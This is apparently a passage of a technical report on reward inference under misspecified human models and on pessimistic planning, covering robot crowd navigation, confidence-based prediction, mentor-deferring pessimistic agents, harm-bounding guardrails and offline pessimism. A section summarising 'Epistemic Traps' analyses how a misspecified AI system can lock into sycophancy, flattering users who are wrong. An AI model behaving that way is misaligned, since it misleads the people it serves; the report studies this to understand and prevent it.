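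Another of their theorems looks worse than it is. If the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the model predicts, for any reason including limited data, no continuous behaviour model (one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour) can guarantee that the resulting error in the reward is small. This is because some people are almost indifferent. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee behave almost identically, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders, which counts as the largest possible distance. Serving either of them the wrong drink makes them only slightly worse off, so the absolute regret is tiny.

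### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied maximum-likelihood (best-fit) inference of a reward parameter θ and measured the behaviour model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour. This divergence is the average, over the actions the person takes, of log(true probability ÷ assumed probability), and is 0 for a perfect model.

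They first construct a case where a tiny bias ruins the inference. A person sets a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and their θ is near 0, which means that they want low settings. The person follows the noisy-choice model except in a tiny interval at the top of the dial, where they are a billion times likelier to stop than the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial's length, the person still stops there only about six times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and the model is about 0.01. But an analyst who happens to see one of those stops, and doesn't know about the bias, will infer that θ is near 1.

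Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such a quirk exists for any assumed model, any dataset and any required degree of closeness. They consider it unlikely in practice because the person's bias would have to fall exactly on the actions the analyst observes. That seems right for accidental biases.

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of an action, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

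expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence.

With plenty of data, maximum likelihood picks the θ whose predictions diverge least from the person's behaviour. If the predictions at the true θ have divergence D, those at the chosen θ therefore have a divergence of at most D. Moving a distance x from the chosen θ raises the divergence by at least cx²/2, so the squared distance to the true θ is at most 2D/c. This argument needs the condition to hold only for the assumed model, which a designer can check, although Hong and colleagues also impose it on the person's behaviour. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

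The condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. The condition is natural for a single choice between flavours of ice cream, but it can fail when people plan ahead. In a 3 × 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so a nearly optimal walker violates the condition.

They also show that a wrong discount factor has a limited effect:

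average KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the discount factors ÷ ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)).

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are limited in size and that a single θ explains the data best. Those assumptions exclude the pair of reward functions in the detour example. The bound is also so loose that the experiments are better evidence than the formula. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound allows a divergence of 500, but a divergence of 5 means that the model's probabilities for the person's actions are typically about 150 times too low.

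Hong and colleagues simulated a walker in three 8 × 4 grids. It could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer one worth 1, and each step had a 30% chance of taking it in an unintended direction. They made the walker either overconfident about its control or too impatient, and then inferred the value of the distant goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. In three versions of the game Lunar Lander, they used 10,000 observations at a time to infer the position of the landing pad from 32 candidates. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In both settings, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

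They then collected flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these people and blended it with a near-optimal pilot in varying proportions, which produced a series of increasingly accurate models. The more accurate models inferred the landing pad's position better. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was a single number, and a blend that contains more and more of the true behaviour must eventually give the right answer. Researchers who improve a model of real people can't add the true behaviour in this way. In Milli and Dragan's gridworld data, the blended model predicted teachers much better without inferring their goals any better.

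### Misjudging the options a person had

A robot that learns from choices also has to assume which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

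Repeated purchases make this error worse. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: that the shopper prefers the flashy pack by one temperature unit, and that the shopper prefers the cheap pack by the same amount. One purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and five purchases raise it to more than 99%. But the shopper saw only one pack, so the purchases are no evidence of preference, and a robot that knew this would have stayed at 50% throughout.

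Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The table measures regret relative to a robot that knows the person's real options, so regret is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

| Options the robot assumes | Who has the best route among their options | Mean regret |
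|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both | 0.040 |
| All of the person's and more | Both | −0.040 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | Only the robot | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Only the robot | 2.059 |

When both sets include the best route, the mistake does little harm on average. The first two rows mirror each other because the person would pick the same route from either set. Swapping the sets therefore swaps the correct and mistaken inferences, which turns a loss into an equal gain.

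The last row is so much worse because the robot's set of alternatives may contain nothing worse than the route the person took. In one case, the person had two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route only with shorter ones that had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long walks and lava. About half of the 2.059 comes from one of the 24 runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is clear how the reversal happens.

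Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, since this makes the last row less likely. This is a reasonable way to guard against the worst case, but in the peanut example the robot's mistake was to assume more options than the shopper had. A larger set protects the robot only if it includes options worse than the one the person chose, so that the choice still counts as evidence of good sense.

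### What irrational behaviour can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, compared many kinds of irrational behaviour. Hong and colleagues cite their finding that an algorithm which knows how a person is irrational can infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the same study found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors, which shrink as the model improves.

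Mistakes can help an analyst infer what a person wants. Suppose three desserts are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a diner, measured in units of the noisy-choice model's temperature. A perfectly rational diner always orders the first, which reveals nothing about how the other two compare. A diner who follows the noisy-choice model orders them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and an analyst can use these frequencies to work out the order of all three and the gaps between them. If the favourite is sold out, an assistant can work out what to order instead only for the second diner.

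*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds a similar contrast between two kinds of learner that are still finding out what they like. One kind is "no-regret", meaning its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that its latest action is the best one, but no method can guarantee recovering the full reward function, because a learner that has settled on a favourite gives no further information about the other options. The other kind keeps making noisy choices while its estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. How often it chooses each option in the long run reveals the rewards of all the options, up to a constant. So a person's full preferences can be easier to learn if they keep making mistakes, provided that the mistakes have a known form.

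Someone who always picks A may want A and be competent, or may want to avoid A and consistently fail, and we cannot tell which from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm cannot reliably learn both a person's reward and a model of their behaviour from one dataset by favouring the simplest combination. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several related tasks, and concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge of the biases. The case for richer models of behaviour is therefore strongest where psychologists have measured a bias independently, because a guessed bias can be as wrong as assuming that the person has none.

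In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a detailed behaviour model with an assumed upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. If a novice driver is assumed to be at most 10 points below the best, they discard every reward function under which another way of driving would beat the novice by more than 10 points. Each additional demonstrator can only remove candidates. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the truly best policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

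Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which maximum-entropy inference and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method becomes as small as desired. Maximising likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, which may not be good when the demonstrators are mediocre. However, their method needs someone to set limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward function, while a generous one rules out very little. No number of demonstrations can rule out a reward function that gives every action the same reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it.

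### Three rules for acting on a set of rewards

The feasible set is the set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour under a given behaviour model. They all explain that behaviour, but they can lead to different policies once the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods for choosing a policy π into three groups. Here, F denotes the feasible set, and regret(π, r) denotes the regret of π in the new environment if r is the true reward function.

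- Best case: minimise, over π, [min over r in F of regret(π, r)].
- Worst case: minimise, over π, [max over r in F and within a bounded region B of regret(π, r)].
- Average: minimise, over π, [∫ w(r) × regret(π, r) dr over F], where w(r) is the weight given to each reward function.

The best-case rule gives a perfect score to any policy that is optimal under at least one candidate reward function. In practice, this means picking one arbitrarily from the set and hoping it is the right one. Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which such methods failed to carry the person's behaviour over to new settings. The worst-case rule applies minimax regret to reward functions.

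The worst-case rule needs the bounded region because the feasible set is unbounded. In the detour example, suppose that the person has a discount factor of 0.9 and the robot will act in an environment where the factor is 0.95. Rewards of 91 and then −100 fit the person's behaviour, and so do 901 and then −1,000, or 9,001 and then −10,000. In the new environment these make the detour worth −4, −49 and −499, so the possible regret of taking it has no upper limit. Rewards of −899 and then 1,000 also fit. They make the detour worth 1 to the person but 51 in the new environment, and larger numbers raise the second value without limit. Going straight home therefore also has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule cannot rank the two policies.

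The usual remedy is to require every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which confines the reward functions to a box. The worst case is then finite, but it depends on the shape of the box, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias this shape introduces. The worst case is also hard to calculate in general.

Even when every reward is known to lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case rule can ignore useful evidence. Suppose a person always chose A over B, and a robot must now choose for them between B and an untried option C. Either choice could lose 2 points, if the chosen option is worth −1 and the other is worth 1, so the worst-case rule ranks B and C equally. The average rule picks C, because B has an expected reward of −1/3 and C has an expected reward of 0 when we average uniformly over the rewards that fit the person's preference for A over B. Averaging is also much easier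 to compute. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so minimising the average regret amounts to planning with the average reward function.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform average over the box can favour some policies over others before anyone has observed any behaviour, even though it weights all reward functions equally. Suppose a person first chooses between two rooms. One room offers a single activity and the other offers two, and each activity has an independent reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each of the three activities is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the second room two times out of three. A robot that starts from the uniform average therefore gives odds of 2 to 1 that the person will enter the second room.

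Lazzati and Metelli regard this as knowledge added without justification, and propose a region B in which every relevant policy gets equal weight. They limit the value of each situation and how far an action can fall short of the best one, rather than limiting each reward. But if the rewards are independent, having more to do in a room is a reason to expect it to contain the better activity. In general, a prior can't be neutral about both rewards and policies. Their prior may also stop being neutral about policies in a different environment, which is where the robot has to act.

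The average reward function under Lazzati and Metelli's prior is very simple and captures little more than the person's behaviour. For a person who acts optimally, it gives 1 to each action the person took in the situations they visited and 0 to the other actions there. In situations the person never reached, all actions get the same reward. Lazzati and Metelli tested robots in 10 × 10 grids, in a new environment where the arrow commands worked backwards. The robots tended to return to the squares the expert had visited and repeat the expert's commands there. This is a modest form of generalisation, since a person who pressed "right" to reach something on the right would now press "left".

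### Terrain that the designer did not foresee

The same problem arises when a designer writes the reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as the goal itself. Their behaviour model is the noisy-choice model applied to the designer:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment / temperature).

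"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training environment contains no lava, so the designer never considers it. A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross lava when it first encounters it. A robot that uses inverse reward design reasons that the written reward would have worked equally well in training whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then samples reward functions from its beliefs and plans by maximin, choosing the path whose lowest total reward under any sampled function is highest. If any of those functions makes lava disastrous, the robot goes around it.

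The drawback of this protection is that the robot treats all unfamiliar terrain the same way. A newly paved road was also absent from training, so the robot has as little evidence about it as about lava. Suppose the direct route crosses three unfamiliar squares and the detour loses 6 points. The detour saves 24 points overall if the squares are lava, at a penalty of 10 points each, and wastes 6 if they are harmless. Taking the detour gives a higher average score only if the probability of lava is above 20%, but a robot using maximin takes it whenever even one sampled reward function includes the danger. If the robot gives lava a probability of 1%, a sample of 10 reward functions includes it about 10% of the time, a sample of 100 about 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost always. The robot's caution therefore depends on the sample size, which most people would choose for computational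 convenience.

Maximin also requires the sampled reward functions to share a zero point. Adding 100 points to every path under one function doesn't change which path scores highest under it. But that function's totals may then never be the lowest, so maximin would ignore any danger that only that function penalises. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares each path with the best path under the same reward function, so the extra 100 points cancel.

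## Planning with several possible models of the world

A planner can know its goal exactly without knowing what its actions will lead to. A delivery robot in a canteen, for example, has to reach the counter without hitting anyone, but it can only guess where people will walk. If it plans cautiously, either by allowing for every movement they might make or by not relying on them to step aside, it can come to a standstill. In a long series of trials, a robot that didn't expect people to make room was also more dangerous than one that did.

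### Why cautious robots freeze

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. Suppose ten people share 20 square metres of floor, and each could walk in any direction at 1 metre per second. After two seconds, each could be anywhere in a circle of about 12.6 square metres, and the ten circles have a combined area about six times that of the floor. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second can move at most 60 centimetres in that time, and needs at least 20 seconds to cross a 6-metre room.

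*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting each person more accurately isn't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew everyone's future path exactly, its best remaining path would get worse as the crowd grew, because each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor. Any uncertainty makes that path worse still. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap to find. Pedestrians get through such crowds because other people make room for them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also attributes the problem both to forecasts that are too conservative and to planners with no model of cooperation.

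"Exact" knowledge here means knowing where people would walk if the robot had no effect on them. A model with this knowledge can fit recordings of pedestrians very well and still be wrong about what happens when the robot moves. This is Manski's distinction between the astronomer and the planner.

Trautman's remedy treats the robot as one more walker and assigns a probability to each combination of paths:

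P(all paths) is proportional to (product of each walker's own path probabilities) × (product, over every pair of walkers and every moment, of 1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the last factor is 0.01 if two walkers are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. The robot looks for the most probable combination, takes its own next step from it, and recalculates about ten times a second. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will move aside, and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejected the stronger assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive.

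He first tested the idea on ten recorded scenes from a university entrance in Zurich, with a simulated robot making the same trip as a real pedestrian. His results average to a path of 370 pixels for the cooperative planner, 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation. The non-cooperative planner stayed farthest from other people on average, but it also had the closest pass, at 8 pixels, compared with 12 for the cooperative planner. A person's shoulders are about 13 pixels wide. The recorded people could not react to the simulated robot, so the cooperative planner benefited from room they had made for someone else.

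Trautman then ran a real robot 488 times across a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, mostly among lunchtime customers who had no instructions. If the robot came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and in 19% of 108 runs when it also had a better model of where people were heading.

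The comparison somewhat favours the cooperative planner, because the non-cooperative one faced denser crowds. If the non-cooperative planner had kept its failure rate at each density but faced the best cooperative planner's mix of crowds, it would have been unsafe in about 48% of runs, still two and a half times the cooperative planner's 19%. Trautman also decided himself when to stop the robot, and he knew which planner was running. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners failed consistently.

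The non-cooperative robot was less safe because of its evasive manoeuvres. It planned as though nobody could see it, so it often crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. Refusing to rely on other people is the safest choice in the worst case only if what the robot does instead is harmless. The trials don't show that relying on people would also be safer for a car, which could kill a person who fails to make way.

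### Widening the forecast when the model fails

A robot can also keep a confident model of people as long as the model works. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone flying near someone on foot. The drone uses the noisy-choice model and treats the shortest route to the person's goal as the best option. Fisac and colleagues interpret the rationality parameter β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. Someone who swerves around spilt coffee that the drone doesn't know about is perfectly rational, but the drone should still trust its forecast less.

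The drone holds a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each step with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β = P(observed step given β) × old belief in β ÷ (sum of the same product over all values of β).

Between updates, it moves its beliefs slightly back towards equality so that old observations gradually lose their influence.

Suppose there are only two values, 10 (confident) and 0.05 (almost no confidence), and the drone starts with equal belief in both. A person 5 metres from their goal takes one-metre steps forwards, backwards, left or right. The value of a step is minus the total distance they will walk if they go straight to the goal afterwards.

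| | Belief in β = 10 | Forecast chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any steps | 50% | 12% |
| After three steps towards the goal | 98% | 0.5% |
| After a further step to the side | 0.1% | 25% |

Fisac and colleagues' drone rejects any plan with a collision probability above 1%. In this example, it could plan to pass close by on the left only after seeing the three direct steps and before seeing the sidestep.

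The experiment replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated drone, which either updated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When the drone knew the person's goal and there were no obstacles, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a spill the drone didn't know about, the updating version kept further away from them than either fixed version and also reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster. In both of these cases, permanently distrusting the model by fixing β at 0.05 made the drone slower than updating β did, and no safer.

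The safety limit is looser than it appears because, to save computing time, the drone uses the collision probability at the single most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole flight. If a flight had ten independent moments with a 1% risk each, the drone would estimate the total risk at 1%, when it is almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues expect frequent replanning to correct this. They also assume that people do not react to the drone, so the method does not address the second cause of freezing.

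Later work has kept the principle. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) widens the range of movements a robot guards against only when confidence falls, because guarding against everything physically possible can be too conservative. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to make the calculation faster.

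### An agent that plans for its worst plausible world

A robot that loses confidence only after a surprise has to survive the surprise. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is cautious beforehand, even about dangers that nobody has described to it. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1, and it can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Uncertainty here concerns what will happen and what reward will follow, so one set of world models covers both. At each step, the agent does the following:

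- It ranks its world models by their current probability and keeps them from the top down until their total probability exceeds a pessimism setting, written here as λ.
- It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward under any of the kept models, and picks the policy with the highest score.
- It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own pessimistic score by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if its own best score is 0.

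The three-hypothesis example from the start of the report shows what λ does. Hypotheses A, B and C had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| λ | Models kept | Worst payoffs of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | A | 100, 70, 10 | Action 1 |
| From 0.6 to just below 0.9 | A and B | 0, 60, 10 | Action 2 |
| 0.9 or above | A, B and C | −200, −20, 10 | Action 3 |

A low λ gives the best-fit choice and a high λ gives the maximin choice. The change is abrupt. C's probability stays at 0.1, but C has no influence on the choice when λ is 0.89 and determines it when λ is 0.9.

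Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. They then prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that E isn't too hard to compute from the agent's history:

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor) ≤ (1 − λ) ÷ (c × w).

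Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world. The constant c measures how w compares with the initial probability of a "doomed copy", a world model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after.

The proof depends on the doomed copy. Until E happens, the copy predicts exactly as well as the true model, so it stays c times as probable. While the agent keeps the copy in its set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor. The agent can drop the copy only if the copy's probability falls to 1 − λ or less, which requires the true model's probability to fall to (1 − λ) ÷ c or less. By a standard inequality, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, which gives the bound.

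The bound can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, λ must be 0.9999999 to limit the risk to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

The agent is also cautious about harmless events. A doomed copy exists for the first use of a better medicine as well as for the first poisoning, and the agent has no evidence against either until somebody has tried the action. At very high settings of pessimism, the mentor therefore has to be the first to try most new things that are easy to describe. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good in a simpler kind of agent. But they argue informally that even a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are at least 99% certain to be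 real.

The agent does not become a copy of its mentor as λ approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who flips a fair coin at every step and earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Whatever the value of λ, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

This example also shows a gap in the protection. A mentor acting alone would rarely make an observer 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin, but with the agent this is certain to happen eventually. According to the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that pushes the observer past 99%. The mentor will therefore probably make it, with an ordinary flip of the coin, after the agent has brought the evidence close to that threshold. A designer who relies on the theorem has to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, as well as in those the mentor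 would have reached alone.

The agent also needs far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models, and its performance guarantees don't specify how long it will take to meet them. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general time limit is possible, because some environments contain traps that an agent can't escape after one wrong move.

### Bounding the probability of harm

If designers can specify what counts as harm, they may not need an agent that is pessimistic about everything. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action and rejects those that might be too dangerous. The probability of harm depends on which hypothesis about the world is true. Since nobody knows this, the method searches for cautious hypotheses, which predict harm but are still plausible given the data.

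In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the true hypothesis eventually becomes the most probable. The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the highest value of

(probability of the hypothesis) × (probability of harm if it is true).

The chosen hypothesis, h, is no more probable than the true hypothesis, but the product of its probability and the probability of harm under it is at least as large as the same product for the true hypothesis. The probability of harm under h must therefore be at least as high as the true probability of harm, which makes it a safe upper bound.

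If the observations depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable one. But by the inequality that Cohen and Hutter use, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true hypothesis always stays above δ times its starting probability. The guardrail can keep every hypothesis that is above δ times its own starting probability and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts.

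Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 90% under them respectively. The average probability of harm is about 1.1%. The last hypothesis has the largest product of the two probabilities, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail rejects the action. If the action is worth 1 unit and harm would lose 50, rejecting the action gives up 0.45 units on average. Rejecting it is better on average only if the loss from harm is more than about 91 times what the action is worth. A loss that large is plausible for a catastrophe but not for most everyday mistakes.

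The version with a cutoff is as abrupt as Cohen and Hutter's rule. A cutoff of 0.5% gives a bound of 90%, while a cutoff of 2% excludes the last hypothesis and gives a bound of 2%. The right cutoff depends on the starting probability of the true hypothesis, which the designer has to guess. The bound also fails if the true hypothesis is missing.

### When the data cannot decide between models

Keeping several models is most useful when no amount of data can separate them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct such a case with a medical AI. The AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and health. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models match all the earlier data perfectly but disagree about the new patients:

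| Share of new patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second causal model | 80% | 40% |

More data on the earlier patients cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict those patients equally well. Bellot and colleagues use the example to show that an outside observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, since the AI could have learned either model.

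The AI's own planning problem is easier because maximin and minimax regret both select treatment 1. It has the better worst outcome (40% of the new patients helped, compared with 20%) and the smaller largest regret (40 percentage points, compared with 60). Both rules still select it if we add every other causal model that fits the data, since treatment 0 could then help from 20% to 80% of the new patients and treatment 1 from 40% to 100%. An AI that had picked the second model as its single best fit would have chosen treatment 0 and might have helped only 20%.

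### When the data favour a wrong model

In the medical example, pessimism protects the agent because the agent still considers both models. A misspecified agent can instead become certain of one wrong model. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that an AI system can settle into bad behaviour this way while acting rationally on what it has learned. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

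In their model, an agent either flatters or answers honestly, and people approve of flattery with probability p and of honesty with probability q. The agent assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It has a single parameter θ for the approval of flattery and uses 1 − θ for honesty, so it cannot represent people who like both. If it flatters a share s of the time, its best-fit value after plenty of data is

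θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q),

and it prefers to flatter whenever θ exceeds 0.5.

Suppose people approve of flattery 60% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always flatters learns that θ is 0.6 and infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps flattering. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.1 and stays honest. The outcome depends on the starting point, and an agent that starts by flattering more than 80% of the time gets stuck with flattery, the worse behaviour. If people instead approve of flattery 20% of the time and of honesty 40%, the agent never settles on either, because each behaviour produces data that favour the other.

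Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if people approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. An agent with a correct model would only need people to approve of honesty more often than flattery. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models confirmed their predictions. However, the threshold of one half comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1, and a different misspecification would change the threshold.

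Under their formulas, Cohen and Hutter's pessimism would not stop the agent from always flattering. Only one value of θ fits best, and with enough data the agent puts nearly all its belief close to that value. The worst case among the models it keeps is then almost the same as the best fit. Even earlier, when the plausible values might run from 0.5 to 0.7, the worst case is 0.5 for flattery and 0.3 for honesty, so the agent still flatters. Keeping every value from 0 to 1 gives both actions a worst case of 0, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing between them. The agent will not ask an honest mentor either, because it expects honesty to earn 0.4 and flattery 0.6.

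Data from a mentor at the start would help more. If half of the early answers were honest, the best-fit θ would be 0.35, and the agent would choose honesty and stay with it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should shape what an agent can believe as well as what it gets rewarded for. The natural correction is to give the agent separate parameters for flattery and honesty, but pessimism can keep even this agent flattering. If it has only ever flattered, it knows that flattery earns 0.6 but knows nothing about honesty, whose worst case is close to 0. An agent that averaged over its beliefs would also flatter at first, since a uniform belief about honesty has a mean of 0.5, but modest evidence in favour of honesty would change its choice. The pessimistic agent needs evidence strong enough to rule out nearly every value below 0.6.

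The mentor can now help the agent move away from flattery, because the agent can conceive of honesty doing better. Suppose the agent knows its mentor is always honest and draws its random margin evenly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. It would then hand over about 4% of its decisions at first, and the mentor's answers would show it that people approve of honesty 90% of the time.

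## The most likely estimate and the cautious estimate from fixed data

A developer who has finished collecting data can't learn more about an option by trying it, and must choose whatever looks best on the existing evidence. The greedy rule is to choose the option with the highest estimate. The pessimistic rule first lowers each estimate, by more where there is less evidence. Theorists have proved that the greedy rule can fail however much data there is, that its worst case is about as good as the pessimistic rule's, and that it is the best rule on average. These results don't contradict each other because they cover different sets of problems.

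### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose 20 options each succeed half the time, and someone tries each of them four times. There is a 72% chance that at least one succeeds every time. Now add another option, known from long experience to succeed 60% of the time. The greedy rule will still pick one of the 20 worse options more than 99.9% of the time, because only one of them has to succeed in at least three of its four trials. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but picking the highest one favors options that got lucky. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

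Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that separates the two kinds of error:

regret ≤ min over options x of [(best true value − true value of x) + (true value of x − estimate of x)] + max over options x of [estimate of x − true value of x].

The minimum is small if there is at least one good option that the estimates don't badly underrate, but the maximum is small only if they don't badly overrate any option. Underrating most options may therefore do no harm, while overrating a single bad one can be enough to lead to a bad choice.

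Buckman and colleagues expect greedy methods to come close to this worst case in practice. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, and no dataset can cover more than a few of them, so some bad policy will probably look excellent. This seems especially likely for language models, which can produce far more answers than people could compare.

### Subtracting an allowance for thin evidence

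Random error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. A simple family of rules therefore scores each option by

average result + a/√n.

The value of *a* is zero for the greedy rule, negative for pessimistic rules, and positive for optimistic rules. Suppose option A averages 0.6 over 100 trials and option B averages 0.8 over 4 trials.

| a | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
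|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |

The pessimistic rule is maximin applied to margins of error. With a = −1, it compares the lowest values within the margins, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so it picks A. Minimax regret picks B instead. Choosing A could lose as much as 0.8, if B is worth 1.3 and A only 0.5, while choosing B could lose at most 0.4, if A is worth 0.7 and B only 0.3. (If no option can be worth more than 1, the largest losses are 0.5 and 0.4.) With two options and symmetric margins, minimax regret always agrees with the greedy rule, because the margins add the same amount to the largest possible loss from either choice.

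The case for pessimism is that it makes most errors irrelevant. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short derivation, which splits the regret into three parts:

- the best option's true value minus its cautious score
- the best option's cautious score minus the chosen option's cautious score
- the chosen option's cautious score minus its true value.

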